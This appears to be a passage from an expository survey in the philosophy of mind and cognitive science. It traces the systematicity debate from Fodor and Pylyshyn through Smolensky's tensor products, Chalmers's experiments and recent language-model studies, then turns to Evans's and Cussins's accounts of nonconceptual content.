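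But the problem of the animals and the cities also arises for language models. Training on text presumably places "elephant" closer to "rhinoceros" than to "apple" because the first two words occur in similar sentences. The resulting structure may mirror relations among animals, but it also mirrors relations among words, and the swap argument gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

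## Whether networks can represent structured thoughts, 1988 to now

The closeness of "elephant" to "rhinoceros" in a network is a relation between single concepts, but whole thoughts also have structure. The thought that John loves Mary differs from the thought that Mary loves John, even though both involve the same people and relation. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain how people think such thoughts unless the networks merely implement a symbol system. Smolensky responded with a method for encoding structure in activation vectors, and Chalmers responded with an experiment.

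### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with language. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the same is true of thought and called this property systematicity. It resembles the generality constraint that the philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed in 1982. Their argument runs as follows:

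1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Systematicity requires the two thoughts to have representations with the same parts, or constituents, and mental processes that can respond to how those parts fit together.
3. A neural network either lacks such representations or has them only because it implements a symbol system.
4. Networks therefore either fail to explain systematicity or offer no alternative to a language of thought.

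The first premise is weaker than that of an older argument from productivity, the supposed ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny that ability by pointing to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most people can't understand. Systematicity concerns only thoughts that people can have. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to animals, predicting that few creatures could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square. They accepted that this was an empirical question and that there were exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the shape of a predator as a whole.

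They supported the second premise by saying that no other explanation seemed available. If "John loves the girl" had no parts, understanding it would no more help someone understand "the girl loves John" than understanding "rabbit" helps them understand "tree". The parts must also contribute their meanings to the whole. As Eric Lormand puts it in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

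For the third premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered networks with one unit for each concept. If the units for John, loving and the girl are all active, the network's state is the same whoever loves whom. A designer could add separate units for "John as agent" (the one who loves) and "John as patient" (the one who is loved). But these two units would be no more related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle", and it would be an accident if a network with one also had the other. They thought nothing important would change if each unit were replaced by a pattern over many units.

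### A sentence as a sum of products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a way to build vectors that represent structures from reusable parts. He described a structure as a set of roles, such as agent and patient, and the fillers that occupy them, such as John and Mary. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written with ⊗. The sum of these tensor products represents the whole structure.

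Suppose that John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), agent is (0.6, 0.8) and patient is (0.8, −0.6). The network needs four binding units, one for each pairing of a filler unit with a role unit. For "John loves Mary", the calculation is:

John ⊗ agent = (1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 0 × 0.6, 0 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)

Mary ⊗ patient = (0 × 0.8, 0 × −0.6, 1 × 0.8, 1 × −0.6) = (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6)

Sum = (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6)

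The same procedure gives (0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8) for "Mary loves John", so the network can distinguish the two sentences. This example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role and a third role unit.

To find the agent, the network multiplies each pair of numbers in the sum by the corresponding numbers in the agent vector and adds the two products. The first pair gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The second gives 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is John. Using the patient vector instead gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Ordinary weighted connections can do this arithmetic. The answer is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If a structure has more roles than the units can keep separate, the fillers interfere with one another and accuracy declines gradually.

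A network that can build one of these sentences this way has everything it needs to build the other. Unlike the designer's two separate units, the patterns for John as agent and John as patient are related, because both contain John's vector. Smolensky wanted the network to then manipulate the sentence by having its units satisfy many soft constraints at once, as they had in his circuit network. If it instead applied symbolic rules one at a time, it might be faster than a conventional program and more tolerant of faults, but it would be just as brittle.

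### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that a constituent, in their sense, must be present whenever the whole is. For example, the word "John" is on the page whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is. In a tensor product representation, only the sum has to be present.

This difficulty does not show in the example above, because each product happens to have two units to itself. Suppose instead that John is (0.6, 0.8) and Mary is (0.8, −0.6), so that their patterns overlap. The two products are then (0.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64) and (0.64, −0.48, −0.48, 0.36), and their sum is (1, 0, 0, 1). Neither product is visible in the sum, and two of the units that both products use are inactive. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), which are the products of different fillers and roles, gives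 the same sum. The network's next step depends on the activity of the four units. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents are imaginary and cannot cause anything, and that mental processes therefore cannot respond to them.

One reply is that the network can still recover John. Multiplying the pairs in (1, 0, 0, 1) by the agent vector gives 0.6 and 0.8, which is John's new vector. The sum has many possible decompositions, but the weights that receive it use a particular one. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, accepted this reply but did not find it very interesting, because a network that always had to extract the constituents before using them would in effect be implementing a symbol system.

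Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* defends Smolensky by separating two levels. Constituents belong to the level at which we interpret patterns, while causation happens among the units. On this view, a constituent can explain why a network treats two sentences alike without being an additional cause. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution. Both sides accept that the units cause the network's behavior, so their disagreement is partly about explanation. But if a network could use a sentence's structure without ever extracting its parts, it would be harder to maintain that such structure has no effect.

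### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers (1990), in *Syntactic transformations on distributed representations*, trained a network to perform such transformations. He first encoded whole sentences as vectors with a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a type of network that Jordan Pollack had devised. A RAAM learns to compress several vectors into one and then to reconstruct them.

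Each word had a localist code over 13 units. The RAAM had 39 input units, enough for three words, followed by 13 hidden units and 39 output units. Chalmers trained it with backpropagation to reproduce its input. Since all the information had to pass through the hidden layer, the activity of those 13 units became a compressed code for the three words. This code was as long as the code for one word, so the network could take it as an input and combine it with other codes. "John loves Michael" needed only one compression. The passive sentence had the parts "Michael", "is loved" and "by John", so the network compressed each of the two phrases and then the whole sentence.

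The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The RAAM learned to encode and decode all 250. Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for the corresponding passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50. In all 50 cases, the RAAM decoded the second network's output into the correct passive sentence. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, was also correct every time.

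A symbolic program would have to take "John loves Michael" apart before rearranging it, but Chalmers's second network never extracted "John" or any other word. He therefore offered it as a counterexample to the claims that implicit constituents have no effects and that networks can handle structure only by implementing a symbol system. The network had not just memorised 75 pairs, because that would not have helped it with the other 50.

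The test was easier than a score of 100% suggests, because the RAAM had already learned to encode all 50 test sentences, which were new only to the second network. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on only a sample of the sentences, it generalised much less well. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up study, attributes this to his choice of codes for the words and reports that 100% generalisation is possible on the original sentences.

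Another limitation is that the second network had probably been trained on every name in every position. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, and so of about 15 of the 75 used in training. The computer scientist Robert Hadley argued that networks of this period fell short of human systematicity. He set a stricter test, in which a network must handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training, and found that none of six well-known models, including Chalmers's, clearly passed. Chalmers agreed that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. He meant the experiment to show what a trained network could do, rather than how people learn.

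The lecture notes *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describe an experiment in which a network had to produce all the words of a sentence at once from the sentence's compressed code. It got every word right for 81% of sentences. Its mistakes usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb, so the codes evidently made a word's grammatical type easier to recover than its identity.

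### Whether systematicity has to be a law

Fodor and McLaughlin had a further objection that would apply even to a perfect version of this experiment. They took it to be a law that minds are systematic, so a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, and a working network shows only that they can be. A designer could wire a network to represent "a loves b" if and only if it could represent "b loves a", but could just as well make its ability to represent "a loves b" depend on its ability to represent "the last of the Mohicans", to use their example.

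In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, Chalmers thought this compared the wrong cases. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet that does not make human systematicity an accident. He asked instead whether a system that developed in a different environment would still be systematic. A complete theory would need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain how development reliably produces it. He admitted that connectionists had done only the first, but suggested that evolution might explain part of the second. Anyone who finds trees to the left of lakes will also find lakes to the left of trees, so a brain prepared for both would have an advantage.

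The demand is also a problem for defenders of symbols, because it is easy to write a symbolic program whose rules accept "John loves the girl" but reject "the girl loves John". The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003) that, for reasons like this, neither approach had properly explained systematicity. Hadley also rejected the appeal to necessity, but he thought that if it were sound, it would probably count against every existing network model, not only Smolensky's.

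### An argument that would prove too much

In his 1993 paper, Chalmers also found a fault in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. Everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that a neural network can implement a symbol system, and that such a network could represent structured thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn show in detail that a localist network cannot represent structured thoughts, and then say that the same applies to distributed networks. Their argument makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems, so if it worked, it would prove that those networks cannot represent structured thoughts either, which is false.

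Chalmers traced the error to the step from localist to distributed networks. In a localist network, each concept has a fixed location, so the only way to combine concepts is to activate several units together. A distributed representation of a concept can change with the concept's position in a sentence. If John is (1, 0), for example, the role vectors given earlier make his pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) as agent and (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) as patient. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had made the related point that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so the two sides could not be disagreeing over whether to have them.

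Some commentators read the original argument differently, as a claim about every system that lacks constituents in the classical sense. On this reading, networks that implement symbol systems are exempt because they have such constituents. Chalmers replied that this version assumes that only classical constituents can support structured thought, which connectionists deny. His objection seems right if the argument is meant as a proof. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued, more weakly, that classical constituents were the only explanation available, and finding a gap in the proof does not provide another explanation. Chalmers acknowledged that flexible representations make structured thought possible in a network without guaranteeing it, and that standard networks of the time did not use them in the right way.

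Neither side persuaded the other. According to Niklasson and van Gelder's *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no leading defender of the classical view had conceded in print that a network explained systematicity without being classical. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) still defended the original dilemma two decades after Fodor and Pylyshyn posed it.

### Compositional generalisation in larger networks

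More recently, researchers have mostly studied how well networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, which is called compositional generalisation. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that networks trained on simple commands often failed badly at this. A network could learn "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" but still fail to carry out "jump twice".

Five years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they largely overcame this failure by changing the training. They trained a standard network, with no built-in symbols, on a long series of small artificial languages in which the same made-up words had different meanings. For each language, the network had to infer the meanings from a few examples and apply them to new combinations. On a test of this kind, 25 people gave the intended answer about 81% of the time, and the network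 did about equally well. In other tests it could also handle new uses of familiar words, but it failed completely when the answers had to be longer than any in its training or the sentences had new kinds of structure. Lake and Baroni had designed the training to produce systematicity, so the result does not show that networks become systematic whenever they learn a language.

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that standard networks learned to combine the parts of tasks in new ways if the networks and training sets were large enough and the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. In the networks that succeeded, a linear calculation on the hidden activity could recover the parts of the task. This fits Smolensky's picture better than Fodor and McLaughlin's, because the parts were recoverable from patterns that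 no one had designed to contain them.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Yang, Campbell and colleagues, also gives evidence of something close to symbol processing inside language models. The researchers gave models sequences that followed a rule such as ABA, in which the first item returns after a different one. They identified three groups of attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. The first group converts the items into something like the variables A and B, the second predicts the next variable, and the third looks up the item that the variable stands for. This is the kind of division between roles and fillers that Fodor and Pylyshyn required, although the models learned it through training. The mechanism explains how the models solve one sort of puzzle, which is a small part of what they do.

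Evidence on the other side came from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which Berglund and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. When asked for a celebrity's parent, for example Tom Cruise's mother, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked for the celebrity, it was right only 33% of the time. Models that they trained on invented facts of the form "A is B" likewise failed to answer questions that started from B. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), Wang and Sun attributed the failure partly to inconsistent representations of the same concept in different roles. If they are right, the models lack some of what a shared constituent is supposed to provide.

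The reversal failure is not quite a failure of systematicity, however. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that anyone who can think one thought can think the other, not that people always remember facts equally well in both directions. When a prompt contained the fact, the models could usually work out the reverse, so they could represent both statements. But learning one did not reliably help them retrieve the other.

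### The language of thought as format and as medium

Findings like these are hard to classify because "language of thought" covers two claims, which Chalmers separates in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. The representational hypothesis is that thought uses representations with a structure like that of sentences. For example, representations of Biden and of being president combine to represent that Biden is president, and each can recur in other combinations. The computational hypothesis adds that the basic items in these representations are also the basic items on which the mind computes. That would make thought symbolic rather than subsymbolic computation. Chalmers accepts the representational hypothesis but rejects the computational one, which he attributes to Fodor's 1975 book.

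He was responding to Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2022), who argue that the case for a language of thought has become stronger since Fodor's book. They describe six properties that tend to occur together in such a language:

- Its representations have discrete constituents, so that one can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact.
- Roles and fillers are independent of each other. John remains the same constituent whether he is agent or patient.
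- Predicates apply to arguments to form something true or false, as in "John smokes".
- There are logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- The representations are available for inference automatically, without the help of a spoken language.
- They can have abstract content, such as "bottle" without any particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not require a language of thought to have all six properties. They rely little on systematicity and draw their evidence mainly from perception, infant and animal reasoning, and people's quick intuitive judgements. They allow that the mind may also use other formats, including ones like those in deep neural networks.

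They deny, however, that tensor products keep roles and fillers independent, because the original elements do not keep their identity in the product. This is true of the patterns in the John and Mary example, where John contributes different numbers as agent and as patient. But extracting the filler gives (1, 0) in both cases. Whether independence has been lost therefore depends on whether the same constituent must be physically present in both sentences or need only be recoverable from them. Smolensky had already disagreed with Fodor and McLaughlin on this question.

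Chalmers thinks the evidence Quilty-Dunn and colleagues present supports only the representational hypothesis. Some of it comes from models of how people weigh probabilities. These models usually describe what the mind calculates but not the steps, and a neural network could carry out the same calculation. Language models also show how the representational hypothesis can be true without the other. A model may represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of separate vectors, one for each word. The representation then has discrete constituents, but the model's processing is still subsymbolic.

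Chalmers uses the same distinction to answer the charge that a network with structured representations merely implements a language of thought. One procedure implements another only if it carries out that procedure in finer detail and gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He argues that the success of deep learning is strong evidence that networks are not implementing symbolic procedures, since nobody has matched their abilities with such procedures. This gives reason to doubt the charge but doesn't disprove it, because a symbolic description might exist that nobody has found. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues identified suggest that some of what a model does may have such a description.

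If Chalmers is right about the rest, Fodor and Pylyshyn could be right that systematic thought needs structured representations (their second premise) but wrong that a network can have them only by implementing a symbol system (their third).

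## Content without concepts, 1982–1994

Most replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to show that networks could have systematic thoughts. One could also reply that a creature may represent the world without being systematic. This reply can draw on *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), a posthumous book by the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans held that thought must be systematic, but that perception represents the world before anyone forms a thought about it. A few years later, the philosopher Adrian Cussins used Evans's work in a theory of how concepts could develop out of something simpler, and he considered neural networks well suited to it.

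### Thought, perception and the generality constraint

Evans's condition on thought, the generality constraint, is that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly must be able to think that John is friendly and that Harry is happy. Evans reasoned that thinking "John is happy" uses two separable abilities. One is the ability to think of John, which is also used in thoughts about his other properties. The other is knowing what it is for a person to be happy, which is not specific to John.

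Evans's constraint is close to systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory of mental machinery had to explain, whereas Evans treated his constraint as part of what it is to have a thought. On his view, a creature that could not recombine the parts of the thought that John is happy would not have that thought.

Some creatures seem to represent things without meeting the constraint. Hutto, in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, quotes an example that the philosopher Ron Chrisley gave in 1993. An infant that hears its mother's voice can represent her as being behind it, and it can represent a glass in front of it. But it can't yet think of a glass as existing unseen, so it can't represent a glass behind it.

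Evans thought that perception in general carries information about the world, which may be true or false, and that concepts are involved only when a person makes a judgement based on that information. Philosophers call such information nonconceptual content, because a subject can have it without possessing the concepts needed to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) contrasts this content with belief. Stating someone's belief that her car is in the driveway in the vocabulary of particle physics would be a mistake, because she does not think about the car that way. A correct statement of her belief may use only concepts she has. Evans's followers deny that this restriction applies to perception.

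Their best-known argument concerns colour. A person may see that two paint chips, red27 and red29, differ slightly, yet have no concept for either shade beyond "red". Evans doubted that anyone understood the proposal that people have a concept for every shade they can tell apart. In 1988, Tim Crane added an argument from the waterfall illusion, in which people who have looked at a waterfall for some time then see a stationary object as both moving and not moving. Crane held that conceptual content must be consistent, and concluded that the content of this experience cannot be conceptual. Evans seems to have regarded perceptual states as unconscious until the person applies concepts, whereas later philosophers mostly applied his idea to conscious experience.

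### Explaining where concepts come from

In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) argued that classical cognitive science had taken its theory of representation from logic. As a result, it explained psychological phenomena by relations among concepts, or between concepts and the organs of sense and movement. For example, a classical theorist can explain why someone takes an umbrella by deriving the action from a belief about rain and a desire to stay dry, which assumes that the person already has the concept of rain.

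An explanation of this kind cannot show how a child acquires the concept. If the child learns it by forming and testing a hypothesis about what rain is, the child must already have concepts in which to state the hypothesis. Fodor concluded that at least the basic concepts must be innate. As Hutto complains, this leaves their origin unexplained.

Neural networks make the gap more obvious. Halfway through training, a network might respond correctly to most horses without having a settled pattern for horses. A theorist who recognises only concepts and relations among them cannot describe that stage. Cussins therefore thought this kind of explanation did not suit connectionism as Smolensky understood it. He proposed describing a person's experience in terms of abilities to act, and looking to networks for the underlying machinery.

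### Reaching for a mug

Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, worked out the idea of abilities in detail. When someone sees a coffee mug on a table, a theorist would normally state the content of the experience by saying what makes it correct, namely the mug, the table and the spatial relation between them. Cussins called such things the realm of reference.

The perceiver can also reach for the mug, follow it if somebody moves it, and notice if it tilts. These abilities, and the senses and muscles behind them, belong to what Cussins called the realm of embodiment. Cussins took from Evans the idea that a theorist can state what the mug is like for the perceiver by listing these abilities. The perceiver sees the mug as something to grasp, drink from, or push over. The abilities do not make it true that a mug is on the table, since it would be there even if nobody could see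 or touch it.

She does this without thinking about her abilities. She has them as know-how, just as most people know how to raise the left hand to a point a few inches above the right ear. They can do it at once, and know that they can, but a full description of the movement would be long and clumsy. A theorist mentions the abilities to identify the content, just as one mentions a mug to identify a belief about it, but the abilities are not the content itself.

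Cussins rejected the kind of two-factor account of content Chalmers suggested, because he wanted the abilities to explain how reference to the world becomes possible. They cannot do so alone, because a creature with nothing else would be aware of how to move as its surroundings changed, but would not perceive the mug as something that others could find or that would still be there after it left. Cussins tried to explain how a creature could come to perceive an independent world, without first assuming a world of objects or a mind confronting it. He coined the word "S/Ojectivity" for this separation of subject from object, since people can also think about their own states of mind, but "objectivity" is close enough.

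### Rain, jam and white rabbits

The theory needs a kind of representation that does not already involve objects and properties. Cussins found one in P. F. Strawson's work on sentences such as "it is raining" and "jam here", which indicate that some feature is present without picking out a thing and describing it. One can count rabbits but not jam, unless one means pots of jam. Feature-placing, as Strawson called it, does not require the speaker to identify anything or to recognise it later as the same thing.

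A creature without language could represent its surroundings in this way. Cussins imagined a sea animal that can move only forwards or backwards. It experiences the water as warm or cold and as bubbly or clear, either in front or behind, which gives eight combinations of a feature and a direction. "In front" has meaning for the animal only through its connection with moving forwards, and does not identify a place that the animal could leave and come back to.

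Cussins argued that such representations have no truth conditions of their own. If "wet here" could be true or false, "wet here and wet not here" ought to be a contradiction. But both halves can be acceptable when there is both wetness and dryness around. They conflict only if "here" refers to the same bounded place each time. Cussins therefore wrote of the conditions under which a creature assents to a feature, and left questions of truth to the theorist who describes the creature from outside.

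Evans had shown that the further step of using "white rabbit" properly requires sensitivity to how the white is spread within the boundary of a single animal. If several brown rabbits sit with their white tails touching, the tails can make a white patch as large as a rabbit. White and rabbit then overlap, but nobody would agree that there is a white rabbit. Cussins concluded that subject and predicate, and with them contradiction and truth, depend on sensitivity to boundaries. The rest of his theory is about how a creature could acquire this sensitivity.

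### The perspective-dependence ratio

He began with ordinary navigation. A creature comes up through a manhole, with no information about how it got there, and has to find a goal that it can recognise by sight. It must arrive in a reasonable time and without searching everywhere. Some starting points allow it to succeed and others do not. The points from which it succeeds make up its zone of competence, and Cussins defined the perspective-dependence ratio as follows:

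ratio = zone of competence ÷ whole territory

Suppose the territory has 100 cells and the creature can see the goal from 12 of them. If it has no other way of finding the goal, its ratio is 12 ÷ 100, or 0.12. It then learns four landmarks, each of which leads to the goal directly or through another landmark. Each is also visible from 12 cells, but 5 of those already belong to the zone, so each landmark adds 7. The zone now has 12 + 4 × 7 = 40 cells, and the ratio is 0.40. If the creature eventually learns to reach the goal from every cell, the ratio is 1.

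| What the creature relies on | Successful starting cells | Ratio | Dependence on perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the goal | 12 | 0.12 | High |
| Seeing the goal or one of four landmarks | 40 | 0.40 | Intermediate |
| No particular starting point or route | 100 | 1.00 | None |

The name is misleading because a high ratio means low dependence on perspective. The best case must also hold for any goal in the territory. Otherwise, a creature that could only walk towards a tower visible from every cell would get a perfect score.

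### Cognitive trails

Cussins then applied the ratio to experience. He imagined a domain of features, like the warmth and bubbles of the sea animal, in which the creature is not yet distinguished from the things around it. A cognitive trail is a path through this domain that coordinates sensation with movement, as when someone reaches out and grasps a mug. Following the trail takes a moment but leaves a lasting mark that makes the way easier to find again. Cussins placed the mark in both the environment and experience, just as a trodden path is both a strip of ground and a guide to walkers.

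Trails cross where one activity opens the way to another. A person pressing on a stone, for instance, reaches a point where it becomes easy to grasp, and later a point where it becomes easy to lift. These crossings serve as landmarks, and with enough of them a creature can get from any point in a region of the domain to any other. The region then has a high ratio, and the trails give it the kind of boundary that "white rabbit" requires. Cussins described objects as distributed over features, since each object corresponds to many points in the domain and each point to many objects. This resembles distributed representation in a network, although the points are moments of experience, not units.

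The theory implies that the possibility of error comes in degrees. Suppose a creature finds its way to a certain place only by landmarks that involve thick, leafy woods. An observer might say that it represents that the place has a thick, leafy wood. But if the wood disappears, the creature is not mistaken about the place, because it has lost its only way of picking the place out. If it can also get there by damp, brown landmarks, it can still identify the place by that route, and can then be wrong about the wood. Its ability to pick out the place has begun to separate from its ability to recognise the feature, as the generality constraint requires.

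The move from territory to experience is the least secure part of the theory. Anybody can count 100 cells, but the points in a domain of features are only actual or possible crossings of trails, and Cussins gave no method for counting them. For experience, the ratio is a way to compare abilities but cannot be measured.

### Stabilisation

Cussins considered and rejected the natural proposal that a content is objective to the extent that its ratio approaches 1, and that a concept is a content whose ratio is 1. The proposal would make the generality constraint an ideal that experience can only approximate, and he wanted a standard that arises from what creatures actually do.

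A high ratio also does not explain how different things can share a property. In an example Cussins adapted from the linguist George Lakoff, John is quivering and hopping mad, Jack's rage is rising like hot liquid, Joan is letting off steam, and Jill has been smouldering for days. Someone might know her way around each image perfectly without treating the four people as having anything in common. She also needs something that groups the four cases under "angry".

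Cussins called the missing ingredient stabilisation, a term he took from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Early photographers, for example, took their cameras apart, coated their own plates and made their own paper. The later Kodak automatic had more parts, but its owner could treat it as a single thing and ignore its insides. In the same way, a creature can stop monitoring a network of trails and treat it as one point in a higher-level domain. People often do this by naming the network.

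People sometimes have to rethink a concept they normally use without effort. Cussins easily understood "my cousin Harry is a judge", because Harry was mature and cautious and occasionally appeared in the newspapers. Then a young Frenchman said that his girlfriend, who was in her early twenties, was training to be a judge. Cussins assumed that the Frenchman had used the wrong English word, until he learned that the French legal system works differently. He suggested measuring stabilisation for a given word as the proportion of sentences containing it that a person can understand without this kind of rethinking. If 18 out of 20 sentences with "judge" cause no difficulty, the value is 0.9.

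The two measures can differ widely. A contorted bodily posture has a high ratio because people can recognise it, adopt it and see it in others, but few postures have names. Pain has a well-established name but a low ratio, because the experience of pain is not of a public object that one can approach from various directions.

Cussins identified objectivity with a way of moving between the two. A creature lays down trails, which raises the ratio, and then stabilises them. When circumstances change and the old trails no longer lead where they should, it has to destabilise them and make new ones. He pictured this process as a spiral. The generality constraint describes only the region where the ratio and stabilisation are both high.

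Cussins used the development of his own views as an example. The terms of his 1990 theory had helped at first and later got in the way. He also said that his 1992 theory, unlike the earlier one, was neither empiricist nor materialist, meaning that it starts from neither the mind nor the physical world. He said that animals stabilise too, but his measure counts sentences and so cannot apply to them. He also gave no test for whether a creature is spiralling in the right way. He claimed only to show that a theory of this kind was possible.

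### Perception as a reason for belief

John McDowell objected to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994). Seeing that the mug is full gives a person a reason to believe that it is full. A blow to the head might cause the same belief, but would not be a reason for it. McDowell argued that only states with conceptual content can be reasons for beliefs, and that perception as Evans described it could therefore cause beliefs, as the blow does, but not give reasons for them. In McDowell's view, perception already has conceptual content, and a judgement endorses some of it.

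This commits McDowell to finding concepts for all the shades that people can see. He suggested that a person looking at a paint chip can use the concept "that shade". His critics replied that a concept must be something one can use again. People can tell two shades apart side by side but often fail to recognise one of them shortly afterwards. Even if people had all these concepts, it would not follow that they need them to see the colours.

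Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, accepted that McDowell's objections defeat some versions of Evans's idea but argued that at least one survives. A defender can argue that a nonconceptual content may be consistent with a belief or make it more probable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Christopher Peacocke proposed a closer connection between experience and judgment. He argued that having the concept of a square partly consists in being ready to apply it when things look a certain way, and that this way of looking is nonconceptual. On his view, the nature of the concept therefore makes such an experience a reason to judge that something is square. Bill Brewer, who sided with McDowell, replied that the person must also recognize the experience as a reason.

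The reply about probability suits contents that can be accurate or inaccurate, such as Evans's and Peacocke's. Cussins cannot use it for feature-placing, because on his account feature-placing has no truth conditions. He could more easily adapt Peacocke's reply, since he holds that a network of trails is the inside of a concept and that people go back to it when the use of a word becomes unclear. McDowell could still ask why the trails count as a reason for the judgement rather than just part of its history.

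### Creatures with no concepts

Peacocke did not at first accept that a creature could have nonconceptual content without having any concepts. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992) he described the content of perception as a scenario, which consists of all the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the experience correct. Each way of filling the space specifies, for every point the perceiver can distinguish, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity and colour.

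He argued that a creature represents space in this way only if it can recognise places again and fit them into a single picture of its surroundings. To do that, it has to keep track of its own changing position, and he thought this required a simple concept of itself. If he was right, nonconceptual content of this kind could not exist before concepts and could not explain how a creature first acquires them.

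José Luis Bermúdez replied in 1994 that a creature can keep track of its position without any concept of itself. Peacocke answered that his argument concerned only scenarios and did not rule out a development from the kind of content Cussins had described. By 2002 Peacocke had accepted Bermúdez's view on scenarios too. That removed an obstacle to Cussins's project but did not show that his account of the development was correct.

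### Correctness without truth

Hutto raised a more basic difficulty. If nonconceptual content is to explain how thoughts about an objective world arise, a theorist cannot define it in terms of truth and reference. But without those notions, it is unclear what would make a nonconceptual state correct or incorrect, and a state that is neither has no content. Hutto thought the appeal to experience in Cussins's 1992 paper did not solve this problem.

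Hutto's solution was to separate correctness from truth, using Millikan's theory. On that theory, a bee's dance is correct when it directs other bees to nectar, because that is its function, even if the bees have no conception of nectar as an object that exists independently of them. Hutto therefore agreed with Cussins that the most basic contents do not present an objective world, but unlike Cussins, he held that they have correctness conditions.

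Cussins's 1990 account includes a notion of failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that success governs the simplest states and truth governs full thoughts. A hand that closes on empty air has plainly failed, but the failure does not determine what the creature represented wrongly. Smolensky's attempt to define accuracy by success had the same problem. Hutto's proposal is more definite about what is misrepresented, but it makes content depend on history, with the familiar consequence that Swampman has no content.

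### The state or its content

Heck also noticed that "nonconceptual" can mean either that a person can be in a state without having the concepts needed to specify its content, or that the content is of a different kind from the content of beliefs. *Nonconceptual content* (Speaks 2009) draws a similar distinction between relatively and absolutely nonconceptual content.

The argument about red27 seems to establish only the claim about states. It shows that someone can see the shade without having a concept of it. Perhaps the experience has exactly the same content as an expert's belief that the chip is red27, and the two differ only in whether having them requires the concept. Some philosophers treat all content as the set of possible situations in which the belief or experience would be correct. On this view, the same set can be the content of both.

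Bermúdez answered in 2007 that this leaves the difference between the states unexplained. If a belief and an experience have the same kind of content, it is puzzling that only the belief requires concepts. A difference in content would be a natural explanation. The blog post *Yes, We Can* also infers the claim about content from the claim about states, but it defines a nonconceptual state as one the subject can be in without exercising the concepts, even if she has them.

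Fodor later also defended nonconceptual representation, arguing that there is good evidence for picture-like representations in the visual system. *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* accepts that these representations exist but finds their relevance to this debate unclear, because a picture and a sentence could be different vehicles with the same content.

Cussins relies less than Evans on the colour argument. The sea animal's representations, unlike beliefs, have no subject, predicate or truth conditions, so if they have content at all, it is of a different kind. Cussins's theory therefore avoids the objection about states only if it can survive Hutto's objection.

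### Nonconceptual and subconceptual

Smolensky's word "subconceptual" refers to a level at which one describes a system, while "nonconceptual" concerns what a subject needs to have a certain content. Suppose Smolensky was right about people, and someone thinks there is coffee in the cup. A precise account of how she arrives at this thought would have to mention the activity of single units, which belongs to the subconceptual level. But the content of the thought is conceptual, because she could not think it without the concept of coffee. Cussins similarly warned against confusing the features in feature-placing with the microfeatures of connectionism.

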